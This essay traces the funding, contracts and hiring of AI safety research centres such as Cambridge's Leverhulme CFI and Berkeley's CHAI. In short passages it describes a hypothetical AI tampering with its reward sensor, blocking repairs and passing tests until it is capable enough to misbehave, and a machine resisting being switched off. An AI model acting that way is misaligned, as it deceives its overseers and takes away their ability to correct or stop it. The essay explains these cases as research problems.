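### Ten years of funding and three-year contracts

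Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the centre's most important achievements would be helping to make this a field in which the best people could expect "lasting careers". He pointed out that the money would last ten years, and he also hoped to raise longer-lasting funding. Young researchers deciding whether to leave an established discipline would know that the centre would still exist when their first contract ended.

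The contracts were not much longer than those elsewhere. All four early postdocs were for three years, compared with two years for FHI's April 2015 fellowship and at most 33 months for CSER's Templeton posts. The first advertisement, which survives on a reading group's blog as *Job* (2016), left room for an extension by promising funds for three years "in the first instance". The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Postdoc position to study Trust and Transparency aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and PhilJobs' *Research Associate in the study of AI* simply gave the term as three years.

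The long grant did make renewal easier. A postdoc who started in April 2017 would have finished in March 2020, six and a half years before the centre's tenth anniversary. At CSER, the researchers' contracts ended on the same day as the grant that paid for them. But CFI may have had a good reason not to promise more at the outset. The Trust's 2018 terms included a review halfway through the grant, and if the first centres faced one too, Cambridge could not have been certain in 2017 that it would receive the money for the later years.

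Later posts were often shorter. In 2023 the centre advertised for a postdoc to join a two-year project with the OECD, according to C2D3's *Research Associate to Kinds of intelligence (Fixed Term)*. *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026) advertised a two-year post with a salary of £37,694 to £46,049. A ten-year core grant does little to lengthen the contracts of people working on separate projects when a centre depends on those projects and each has its own end date.

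The centre's staff page gives dates for a few people who left, including two whose jobs there were brief. One was a research fellow from 2017 to 2020, the length of a single contract, and the other from June 2019 to April 2021. Both are still associate fellows.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reports that former staff obtained "tenure and other positions" at institutions including Toronto, Glasgow, the London School of Economics and Oxford. These cases may not be representative, because the page reporting them is meant to attract applicants, gives no numbers and does not mention anyone who failed to find a post. Still, the appointments are evidence that hiring committees outside the field valued the work, which was far from certain in 2014.

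Shevlin's career best supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. He stayed in Cambridge, became an associate director of CFI and took charge of its educational programme. In 2026 Google DeepMind hired him as a philosopher to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. He was to start in May and keep a part-time role at the centre, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. He had stayed for nine years, much longer than most of FHI's recruits stayed in one place, but his case alone does not show how often the centre renewed contracts.

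### From superintelligence to feminist AI

The centre's scope was broad from the beginning. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the safe long-term development of AI would be at its core, but that it would look beyond CSER's concern with catastrophe and superintelligence to nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. In the press release he also mentioned the responsible development of technology and the study of different kinds of intelligence.

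The centre's supporters had different dangers in mind. In statements published in the centre's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Stephen Hawking warned that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The AI pioneer Margaret Boden was more worried about the technology's limitations, which she thought could be gravely dangerous if people used it uncritically. To address Boden's concern, the centre would have to study systems already in use.

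Price's list of projects included work on aligning AI with human values, which is part of technical AI safety, and studies of fairness in machine learning, the effects of AI on democracy, and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. The range has since widened to include consciousness, feminist approaches to AI, how AI can worsen injustice, and its effects on the natural environment, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

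A donor who cares only about catastrophic risk would see this as a loss of focus. If the CFI researcher quoted earlier was right that perhaps a quarter of the staff worked on the governance of very advanced AI, that was about six people in 2025. If a quarter of the Leverhulme grant had also gone to such work, that would have been £2.5 million over ten years, enough to employ roughly four postdocs at a time. Counting the full £10 million as AI safety funding therefore exaggerates what the field received.

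But a narrower centre would not necessarily have had more people working on catastrophe. The Trust wanted something that did not exist anywhere, and a second CSER would probably not have qualified. In the 2018 round it also expected centres to draw on a range of disciplines. Without a broad CFI, the Trust might have funded a centre on a quite different subject and given no money to AI safety.

The breadth also made the subject easier to teach. CFI launched a part-time master's course in AI ethics, which was entering its fourth year in late 2023, and followed it with a full-time master's in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* describes students from large technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service, along with lawyers, artists and journalists. Few of them would have enrolled on a course about superintelligence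 alone. As at CSER, the courses gave the university a lasting reason to employ people in the subject.

The broad remit seems to have been an advantage for academic jobs, but its value for preventing a catastrophe is much less clear. Some of the research could help with both near and distant problems. For example, the project with the OECD aimed to work out from AI systems' test results which tasks they could do at work, and people need similar methods to judge how close AI is to human abilities. Research on injustice or on the stories people tell about machines may be just as worthwhile, but it is less closely related to catastrophic risk.

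### The end of the ten years

CFI opened in October 2016, so ten years of funding from that date would end in October 2026. It is not clear whether the Trust has extended the grant or whether the centre has any of it left. Under the 2018 terms, the Trust did not normally make follow-on awards, and a university that wanted to keep its centre had to find the money itself.

Cambridge began to make the centre less dependent on the grant several years in advance. In November 2023 CFI joined CSER in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as the institute's director. Earlier that year CFI had advertised for an associate teaching professor to lead its courses, although the post was half-time and guaranteed for only three years at first.

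By October 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity had announced two assistant professors at CFI. Peters had become assistant professor in ethical design, and Lucius Caviola, who studies the psychology of moral judgements, had taken a post in the social science of AI. The institute did not say whether these posts were permanent, but the equivalent posts CSER advertised were not. The digital minds postdoc advertised in February 2026 was for Caviola's project on how people make moral judgements about artificial minds.

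That contract was to run from May 2026 to May 2028, well past the centre's tenth anniversary, so at least some of its research was due to continue. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, became CFI's executive director and a research professor, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Cave remained academic director and became co-director of the institute. The university is asking philanthropists and companies to support CFI, and its website takes donations by credit card.

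## Berkeley and Open Philanthropy: grants to professors and students

Stuart Russell's share of the Leverhulme grant was about $1.5 million over ten years. In August 2016, a few weeks before the Leverhulme centre opened, Open Philanthropy gave him almost four times as much to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI consisted mostly of professors and their doctoral students, so it trained new researchers as well as employing qualified ones.

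### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI risk

Earlier that year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had written an essay explaining why AI risk would be a major priority. He judged causes by their importance, how much others neglected them, and their tractability, meaning whether more work was likely to achieve anything.

The case for importance depended on the estimate, mentioned earlier, of at least a 10% chance within 20 years of AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called this "transformative AI". He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, because people would take precautions. His argument relied on expected value, which a donor calculates by multiplying the size of a benefit by its probability. Research with only a one-in-ten chance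 of mattering within 20 years would have to do more than ten times as much good as work that is certain to matter to have the higher expected value. Karnofsky believed the stakes were high enough for this.

Karnofsky considered the risks neglected because few people in the large and growing field of AI research worked on them. The organisations that studied them, such as FHI, had few staff with much experience of mainstream AI research, and mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to take up the subject. He knew of no other private funder on a similar scale to Musk, who was by then putting his time and money into OpenAI.

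His main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and its designers might use methods so different from those of 2016 that early technical work would be useless. He became less worried once he thought there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years and researchers had described problems they could already work on. In one of his examples, a program learns to play a video game by trying to maximise its score. A more capable system, acting in the real world, could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and stopping anyone from repairing it. It might pass every test beforehand, because the behaviour would appear only once the system was capable enough to carry it out.

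Karnofsky thought that paying for the research would increase the number of technically trained people who understood the risks, even if the research came to nothing. That was much of what Open Philanthropy hoped to achieve in the near term. Researchers therefore had to be able to build normal academic careers in the subject, and students to write theses on it under professors who knew it well.

Before making large grants, Open Philanthropy's staff asked 35 AI researchers they did not know well for confidential conversations, and 25 had taken place when Karnofsky wrote. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, and a few prominent people who were probably sceptical declined to talk. The conversations are weak evidence that experts agreed with Karnofsky, but better evidence that established academics would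 be willing to work with a funder who held his views.

Open Philanthropy prioritized AI risk more in its use of senior staff's time than in its spending. According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, it recommended about $11 million in grants on the subject in 2016, out of more than $100 million in total. It recommended about $21 million for preventing pandemics and biological attacks, and $20 million for criminal justice reform. Half of the $11 million was for CHAI.

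### The grant to start CHAI

CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced the grant on 29 August 2016. It was for $5,555,550 over five years, or $1.11 million a year. The total was nearly five times what Open Philanthropy had given to FLI's 2015 competition.

Seven other professors joined Russell. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were also at Berkeley, and the other four were computer scientists at Cornell and the University of Michigan. All eight could already supervise students, so CHAI did not have to wait for a university to create senior posts.

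Open Philanthropy (2016) gave three reasons for funding a centre. The centre would make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps specialise in it. It would also let people already working on the subject spend more time on it. Finally, a well-funded group at a leading university would help establish the subject as part of mainstream AI. Open Philanthropy was studying how donors had built other academic fields, and had the impression that successful donors very often paid for new centres.

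Open Philanthropy also had confidence in Russell. Its staff knew of no other mainstream academic as senior who was as focused on the risks that concerned them.

Russell estimated that a fully funded centre would spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant would cover between half and three-quarters of the first year's budget, but only 16% of the eventual annual budget. He had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Leverhulme money, most of which he had already committed or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the result, because competition was intense and the decision was many months away. It also thought long-term funding would help Russell recruit.

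In a forecast recorded with the grant, the staff gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good. At $2 million a year, the founding grant would have lasted less than three years.

### Why CHAI spent so little at first

Farquhar's estimates, which AI Impacts republished, put CHAI's spending at $50,000 in 2016 and $500,000 in 2017. Spending the grant evenly from the day of the announcement would have used about $370,000 by the end of 2016 and another $1.11 million in 2017.

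Farquhar counted money in the year people did the work, and CHAI was announced on 29 August, when only four months of 2016 remained. American departments usually admit doctoral students once a year, to start in late summer, so the first students who applied because of CHAI could not arrive until the autumn of 2017. Until then, CHAI could pay only people already at the universities and any postdocs and staff it managed to hire. Fifty thousand dollars would have covered about two graduate students for the rest of 2016.

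The forecast for 2017 may have been too low. Russell had planned to spend three or four times as much in the first year, although he did not get all the money he wanted. If Farquhar had assumed that CHAI would spend an even share of the grant in 2017, the forecast for academic technical research would have been $2.09 million, a rise of 71% that year, rather than $1.48 million, a rise of 21%.

The entry for CHAI does not cover all of Berkeley's research in 2016. Farquhar listed Russell's FLI award separately, and under his schedule it added about $127,000 that year. Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI that spring, before the centre existed.

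### What the students worked on

Most AI systems pursue an objective that their designers have fixed in advance. CHAI's researchers wanted to replace these with machines that must learn a person's goal while helping to achieve it, as in the Berkeley paper described earlier. They called the mathematical version an assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, was the first author of the Berkeley paper, which appeared in 2016, and of a 2017 paper on why such a machine might let people switch it off.

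Suppose, for example, that a machine has a plan that is equally likely to gain its owner 10 points or lose them 20. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the average result is a loss of 5 points. If it switches itself off, the result is zero. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner knows whether the plan is good, the owner will accept a good plan and stop a bad one, for an average gain of 5. The machine therefore does best by leaving the owner in control.

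The argument fails if the machine is wrongly certain that its plan is good, because it then expects to learn nothing from the owner's decision. Russell (2020) acknowledged in *Progress Report* that a machine with mistaken starting assumptions could still resist being switched off. The earlier paper had solved part of the problem, and its assumptions were precise enough for other researchers to criticise.

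By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, five staff, and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them doctoral students. Six doctoral students had just arrived to study with Russell and Dragan, the largest intake so far. It is not clear how many people CHAI employed in its first two years, but attendance at its annual workshop suggests growing interest. The workshop had 30 participants in 2017, 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic forced CHAI to hold it online.

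Just over half of the participants in 2020 reported that the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. CHAI chose the participants largely on the recommendation of earlier ones, so many were probably looking for reasons to change their work.

### Paying for candidates who did not yet exist

When FHI advertised its technical fellowship in December 2015, it could hire only someone who already had the right training. Paying professors to take on students increases the number of people qualified for such a post, but it takes years.

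Dewey described building a field as a chicken-and-egg problem, because students need professors who can supervise the subject and professors need students who want to study it. Both also need workshops where they can meet others doing similar research, preferably at the big conferences, which matter more than journals in machine learning. Open Philanthropy started by funding professors and relied on them to support students.

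A doctorate in the United States usually takes about five years, so a student who started one at CHAI in the autumn of 2017 would finish in about 2022, a year after the founding grant ended. Students who changed direction partway through a doctorate produced results sooner. Rohin Shah began his doctorate studying the theory of programming languages, switched to AI safety, joined CHAI in the autumn of 2017 and finished three years later.

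The funder thought transformative AI could arrive within 20 years. Dewey argued that, despite the delay, training doctoral students was among the best options even on a short timescale, because many of them already had most of the technical skills they needed.

Open Philanthropy's next large grant of this kind was $2.4 million for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, where Yoshua Bengio led a group of professors. Karnofsky counted it among the grants for 2016, but Dewey described it as fairly recent in 2017. Dewey hoped to interest the students due to arrive in Montreal that autumn. Farquhar's forecast for 2017 has no entry for Montreal.

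Dewey was also making planning grants to other professors, which gave him time to talk with them and their students about where their interests overlapped with Open Philanthropy's. He preferred this to inviting proposals because the problems he cared about were unusual and hard to explain. The long conversations also made it harder for researchers to relabel their existing work as AI safety, which had worried Open Philanthropy after FLI's competition. But having them with each professor limited the number of grants a small staff could make.

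Dewey next hoped to pay students directly, through a fellowship for doctoral students starting in the autumn of 2017, though he expected to work out the details by trial and error. Fellowships are a common way to support doctoral students in machine learning. Under a grant to a professor, the student usually works on the professor's project. Dewey wanted students to start thinking about AI safety early and be free to try many different approaches, and he expected many of the best ideas to come from them.

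This approach suited technical AI safety much better than AI strategy. Computer science departments already had professors with the right skills, and Open Philanthropy could use grants to persuade them to try a new problem. Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build the field of AI strategy. It could not find an academic discipline whose members understood international politics, the history of technology and machine learning, so it funded FHI and made a few experimental grants to academics and others.

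### Where CHAI's researchers went

Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, wrote that six students had completed doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. One of the six, Karthika Mohan, had in fact finished a postdoc. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, named four more people who completed doctorates in the year to April 2023. Their next posts were:

| Researcher | Finished at CHAI | Next post |
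|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Doctorate, 2020–21 | Research scientist at DeepMind |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctorate, 2020–21 | Assistant professor at MIT |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Doctorate, 2020–21 | Postdoc at Cornell Tech |
| Vael Gates | Doctorate, 2020–21 | Postdoc at Stanford |
| Thanard Kurutach | Doctorate, 2020–21 | Research scientist at Cruise, a self-driving car company |
| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc, 2020–21 | Assistant professor at Oregon State University |
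| Adam Gleave | Doctorate, 2022–23 | FAR.ai, a new AI safety research organisation |
| Michael Dennis | Doctorate, 2022–23 | DeepMind |
| Paria Rashidinejad | Doctorate, 2022–23 | Postdoc at Berkeley |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Doctorate, 2022–23 | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |

Nine people completed doctorates at CHAI in these two and a half years, a little under four a year. Five stayed in universities and four left. A centre with 25 doctoral students who each take five years would eventually produce five graduates a year, but CHAI was still growing when most of the nine began, so its lower rate is reasonable.

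The new professors matter mainly because they could ease the shortage of supervisors that Farquhar had noticed in 2017. Russell believed that Hadfield-Menell was the first person hired to the faculty of a major university after giving a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who became interested in CHAI's work through the 2016 course, joined Princeton as an assistant professor. Counting Mohan and Bajcsy, at least four of the new professors could supervise students of their own. Not all of them specialise in catastrophic risk; Fisac works largely on keeping robots and self-driving cars safe around people.

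It is harder to say how much of this was due to Open Philanthropy. Hadfield-Menell was already doing his most influential work at Berkeley when the grant arrived, and some of CHAI's students had supervisors with other funding. Russell also listed Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford professor, among CHAI's alumni, but she belonged to another Berkeley laboratory and finished her doctorate in 2017, so the founding grant can have contributed only a little to her training. Shah is a better example of the grant's effect, since he changed subject and joined after CHAI had opened.

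### Larger grants and fewer new students

Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, continued to support the centre. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records an extra $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. A renewal followed in January 2021, seven months before the founding grant was due to end. It was worth $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Together with the founding grant, these grants come to $17.7 million.

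Annual funding had more than doubled, and the renewal was meant to expand research and student training. But the number of new doctoral students seems to have fallen. CHAI added eight graduate students between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Six had probably arrived in autumn 2020, so perhaps only two started the following year, and two more joined in the year to April 2023. Over the same periods, the number of new postdocs rose from one to three. The renewal may have paid largely for existing students and for more senior staff, such as Jonathan Stray, whom CHAI hired full-time to study social media recommendation systems.

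Russell gave the same staff numbers in 2022 as in 2020, in the same words, so they do not show whether the centre was still growing. The estimates of roughly 10 to 18 people for 2025, mentioned earlier, exclude some of those counted in the 2020 total, so they do not prove that CHAI had shrunk.

The centre was still producing notable research in 2023. Gleave, Dennis, Russell and others had found a strategy that beat Go programs that normally play far better than any human, though a human opponent would easily have seen through it. Russell presented this as a warning that such systems can be fragile even when they appear to work well. The five-year period that began with the renewal ended in January 2026.

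### The influence of one donor

At the start, Open Philanthropy provided most of CHAI's money. It supplied about 80% of Russell's known annual funding, if the DARPA grant is left out, the FLI award is spread over three years and the Leverhulme share over ten. Four years later, gifts from organisations and individuals were still CHAI's main source of support. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, with money from the National Science Foundation.

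A field with one large donor may end up studying the questions that donor finds interesting and hiring people who agree that those questions matter. Karnofsky worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", in which its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced its opinions. In the same essay, he described its links with that community as an advantage. Dewey, for example, had worked with FHI, FLI and MIRI, so he knew the people who had thought longest about the risks, though they were also the most likely to share his assumptions.

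Open Philanthropy influenced CHAI mainly by choosing Russell. He was already working on how machines could learn human values, so it did not have to tell him what to study. It picked him largely because his concerns were so close to its own. An equally eminent professor who thought the risks were remote, or preferred another approach to them, would have had less chance of a grant. Open Philanthropy had more direct influence through the planning grants, because its staff discussed with professors and students which projects would be most useful.

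The donor had less control over who joined the centre. The AI laboratory's admissions committee, which included several CHAI professors, reviewed applicants to study AI at Berkeley. A fellowship that pays students directly gives the funder more influence over individual careers, unless outside academics choose the fellows.

Open Philanthropy's best defence is that hardly anyone else was offering the money. It knew of no other funder who would consider giving CHAI substantial support in the near future, and Russell did not plan to announce a centre without such support. If Open Philanthropy had held back to avoid having too much influence, there would probably have been less research on AI safety in 2016, rather than a wider range of it. This defence is weaker now that several other large donors support the field.

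CHAI also had its work judged by people outside the donor's circle. It sent most of its papers to the most selective general AI conferences, because Russell did not want the subject to stay within a small, isolated community. Reviewers there could reject weak work, and the committees that hired Hadfield-Menell and Fisac had no need to please Open Philanthropy. But reviewers are much better at judging whether a proof is correct than whether the problem matters for human survival. The field still relied heavily on its funders to judge that.

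A dominant donor can also change its priorities. In early 2017 Open Philanthropy decided to make fewer new grants on immigration, land use and macroeconomic policy, partly because the person responsible for them had been busy with other work. Five-year grants protected CHAI from a sudden decision of this kind, but they were barely as long as a doctorate. When the six students arrived in autumn 2020, the founding grant had less than a year left. Without the renewal in January 2021, they and their supervisors would have had to find most of the money for their doctorates elsewhere.

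## Why the new posts were hard to fill

CHAI could train its own researchers because Berkeley already had the professors. Oxford and Cambridge were mostly looking for people who had finished their training, and Luke Muehlhauser, who later led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, doubted there were enough of them. He addressed an appeal to "AI safety lurkers", people who followed the subject but had never taken an active part.

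In the Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the appeal, he pointed out that new money had created jobs. But no university had a graduate programme in long-term AI safety, so there was no steady supply of new experts. Oxford's failed search was an early sign of this shortage. He therefore wanted suitable people who had kept quiet to come forward.

The copy of Muehlhauser's appeal is undated, but he probably wrote it in December 2015 or soon afterwards. In the blog's numbering, it comes after the Lifeboat Foundation's *Can The Existential Risk Of Artificial Intelligence Be Mitigated?* (2015), posted on 7 December. He expected Cambridge, Imperial College London and Berkeley to hire next, and in its December newsletter MIRI named all three as partners in the new Leverhulme centre. Conn (2015), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*, publicised FHI's four fellowships on 8 December.

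If Oxford's failed search was for FHI's AI safety fellowship that spring, short notice is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) had advertised what seems to be the same post by 29 March, so candidates had about four weeks to apply, rather than the 12 days between Dewey's message and the deadline.

FHI also had to expand quickly. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy put FHI's annual budget at about $1 million. The grant for SAIRC, which FHI shared with Cambridge, averaged another $500,000 a year.

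### Counting posts and specialists

FHI, CSER and CFI advertised or promised about 23 posts in 2015:

| Posts | Number | Specifically on AI | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, spring | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FHI, December | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| CSER, March | up to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CSER, October | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CFI, promised in December | about 10 | about 10 | at least 1 |
| Total | about 23 | about 14 | at least 3 |

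MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had between 10.5 and 12.5 technical researchers at the end of 2016, according to estimates by AI Impacts. The three centres therefore wanted about twice as many researchers as the main technical groups outside the universities had a year later.

This comparison makes the shortage look worse than it was. Nine of the 23 posts were not specifically on AI, and one of CSER's was for a project manager who would also do some research. CFI's posts ranged from machine learning to personal identity, and it advertised them only in late 2016 and 2017. FHI's technical post in December may have been its spring post advertised again. If so, there were 22 posts in total, and perhaps only two of them needed a technical researcher.

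Even two technical posts could be hard to fill, because the existing specialists already had jobs. If FHI had hired one of MIRI's seven fellows, MIRI would have lost a seventh of its research team without any gain to the field as a whole, which could grow only by attracting newcomers.

The known results suggest that FHI had most of the difficulty filling posts. CSER and CFI seem to have found most of the people they wanted, but only two of FHI's four December fellowships have known holders.

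### Why a post with many applicants could stay empty

When FHI advertised the December fellowships, a reader asked whether the institute was short of people or of money. A staff member replied that it was "way more talent constrained". British groups working on existential risk had raised about $10 million from donors outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The same reader was reluctant to pursue a career in the field, partly because FHI expected more applications than it could answer.

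CSER had less trouble hiring. In the discussion under Sean OH and Ryan's advertisement, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the selection panel had turned down several people he would usually have considered excellent. But he expected the next rounds at CSER and FHI to use up more of the available talent. When someone reminded him that Nick Beckstead, a former colleague, had called jobs in the field "very competitive", he agreed that they still were, although the money and the number of places to work had grown dramatically since Beckstead wrote that.

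A post can attract many applicants and still be hard to fill if few of them could do the job. Suppose 200 people apply for a technical fellowship. If one in ten has research training in machine learning, and one in ten of those knows enough about controlling advanced AI to improve on existing proposals, only two candidates are left. If each has an even chance of taking another job, there is a one-in-four chance that both will and the institute will have to advertise again.

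CSER's posts required skills that more people had. If ten suitable people apply and each again has an even chance of going elsewhere, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand. To rejected applicants, this search looks just as competitive as the first.

FHI could find more candidates by accepting people who knew machine learning but not AI safety, as it offered to do in December. In the example, this would raise the number of suitable candidates from two to 20, but FHI would then need to teach AI safety to the person it hired.

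### Training and supervision

The best explanation for FHI's difficulty in filling its technical post is that AI safety had no graduate programme. FHI hired Leike, who had a doctorate in a neighbouring subject, reinforcement learning, and was already interested in AI safety. In 2015, finding someone with both the training and the interest was largely a matter of luck.

A shortage of trained researchers is a poor explanation for why CSER's posts were hard to fill. CSER's announcement of the October round, *New positions and recent hires*, included questions about future generations, moral uncertainty, and how to judge a small probability of a very large benefit. Philosophers and economists already worked on such questions, and universities trained many people in both disciplines.

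In AI strategy, by contrast, nobody was sure what training the work needed. AI Impacts suggested that this was why funding for non-technical work had grown more slowly than the field as a whole. Strategy's share of spending fell from 46% in 2014 to 23% in 2016, according to Farquhar's figures. He proposed setting up a master's or doctoral course at an existing university. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) later did something similar with its Research Scholars Programme, which *Open Positions at FHI* describes as a place for people without doctorates, or for postdocs who wanted to change fields.

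The shortage of supervisors explains less well why a particular search failed. Universities expect postdocs to work largely independently, and Leike was already publishing his own research when he arrived. The shortage mattered most for people who might have become good candidates three or five years later.

### Doctorates, pay and contracts

The reader who asked about FHI's shortage of people also suspected that its demand for doctorates was part of the cause. That cannot be right if the spring fellowship was the one Oxford had to advertise again, because FHI had made both a doctorate and expertise in machine learning optional for that post. CSER required doctorates in its first round and still had a strong field of applicants. In December, before FHI made its exceptions clear, its requirement may still have put off some able people, although it did not keep out Brundage.

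Pay is a more plausible cause. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* summarises Vipul Naik's suggestion that organisations short of talent might be paying too little, though he also saw reasons to think otherwise. By the estimates used earlier, a safety researcher cost a company about three and a half times as much as a postdoc cost a British university.

FHI could not easily have matched the companies' pay, because Oxford sets a job's pay band by grading the job. Even without that rule, higher pay would have made it easier to attract candidates but reduced the number FHI could hire. At the companies' rates, the SAIRC grant would have paid for fewer than two researchers at a time, rather than nearly six. Whether an organisation is short of people or money therefore depends partly on what it is willing, or allowed, to pay.

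Low pay did not stop CSER from hiring, probably because few of its candidates could have earned a company researcher's salary. A philosopher who turned down a postdoc in Cambridge was likely taking another university job at a similar salary.

Contracts of two or three years were normal for postdocs in philosophy and social science, so CSER's terms were no worse than those its candidates would find elsewhere. A machine learning researcher, however, might have been able to take a permanent company job instead. But nobody involved in the searches is known to have said that a candidate refused because the contract was short. Leike left FHI with more than a year remaining on a two-year fellowship, so a third year would probably not have kept him.

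### Slow universities and company jobs

Slow hiring explains why many of the posts stayed empty for months, but CSER and CFI eventually found people. Slow hiring can lose a centre a candidate only if another employer makes an offer first, which was more likely for programmers than for philosophers.

Companies had very few safety jobs to offer in 2015. They paid for the equivalent of little more than two full-time safety researchers that year, using Farquhar's figure of $300,000 per researcher, and OpenAI did not exist until December. Companies probably affected FHI's spring search mainly through their ordinary AI jobs, which were open to the same candidates.

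Companies began competing directly for researchers in 2016, when several important ones left MIRI, FLI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI, according to AI Impacts. Leike's move to DeepMind left FHI with two of its three research fellows in AI safety, Armstrong and Evans.

The moves continued as the field grew. Brundage went to OpenAI, and Shevlin and two of CHAI's doctoral graduates went to DeepMind. Each had studied or taught the subject at a university that then had to replace them.

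The field did not necessarily lose when researchers went to companies. A safety researcher at DeepMind had access to the most advanced systems and more computing power, and might have more influence over how the company used its technology. Universities lost more, because they also needed experienced people to supervise the next students. It might take a university five years to train a researcher whom a company could hire in months.

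### What organisations told 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours asked effective altruism organisations about their shortages in three successive years. Its *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reports an August 2016 survey of 16 organisations, including FHI, CSER, MIRI and AI Impacts. Each rated itself on a scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding). The average was 2.1, or 1.6 with larger organisations weighted more heavily.

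The next survey used separate scales from 0 to 4 for shortages of talent and funding, so an organisation could report both. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) covered 38 people, most of them at a meeting of the movement's leaders in California in August 2017. Their average ratings were 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reported averages of 2.8 and 1.5 from 37 people in June 2018, including one each from CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI.

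In 2017 the charity also asked leaders how much more good their organisation could do over three years if it had twice as much money, or twice as many applicants of the same quality. The average answers, weighted by the organisations' size, were 28% for money and 49% for applicants.

Their answers about particular skills are more useful for explaining the university posts. Respondents could choose up to six skills that their own organisation would need over the following years, and up to six that the whole movement would need. The numbers choosing some of them were:

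| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| General research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Machine learning and technical AI | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Hardly anyone wanted more philosophers, and 80,000 Hours attributed this to the number of philosophy graduates already in the movement. This helps explain why CSER, whose first grants leaned towards philosophy and social science, could find strong candidates while FHI struggled. Demand for operations staff doubled within a year. CSER had been short of them since 2015, mainly because most of its grants did not cover operations staff.

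Organisations in the 2016 survey thought they were short of talent, but their managers spent on average 12% of their time on fundraising and only 9% on hiring. 80,000 Hours suggested that the right candidates might not exist, that organisations might be putting too little effort into hiring, or that they might be spending the time on keeping existing staff. CSER's experience may also help explain the finding. An assistant there might have given Ó hÉigeartaigh time to repeat his long search for candidates, so more money for administration could have eased what looked like a shortage of talent.

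The organisations surveyed put a high value on successful appointments. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked how much money would compensate an organisation for being without a typical recent recruit for three years. The median answer was $250,000 for a junior employee and $1 million for a senior one. The junior figure is about $83,000 a year, almost the full cost of a British postdoc. But the question was about people the organisation had already chosen and partly trained, so 80,000 Hours warned that the next applicant would be worth less.

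The survey results do not measure AI safety alone, because the averages combine answers from people at FHI and MIRI with those from people at animal and global health charities. Many respondents answered quickly, and in 2017 some misunderstood one of the harder questions and gave inverted answers. 80,000 Hours also already had a position, having argued since 2015 that the movement should worry more about gaps in talent than in funding.

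In April 2019 the charity added a warning to the 2017 and 2018 results. Its staff thought the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that it was more useful to discuss which skills a particular problem needed. This applies well to the university posts, since calling both centres talent-constrained doesn't show that FHI needed machine learning researchers and CSER needed administrators.

### From too few candidates to too few places

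By about 2023 some employers instead had more good applicants than they could hire. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued that the field was turning away far too many able people. Apollo was new, but its first hiring round drew enough good applicants to staff several more organisations.

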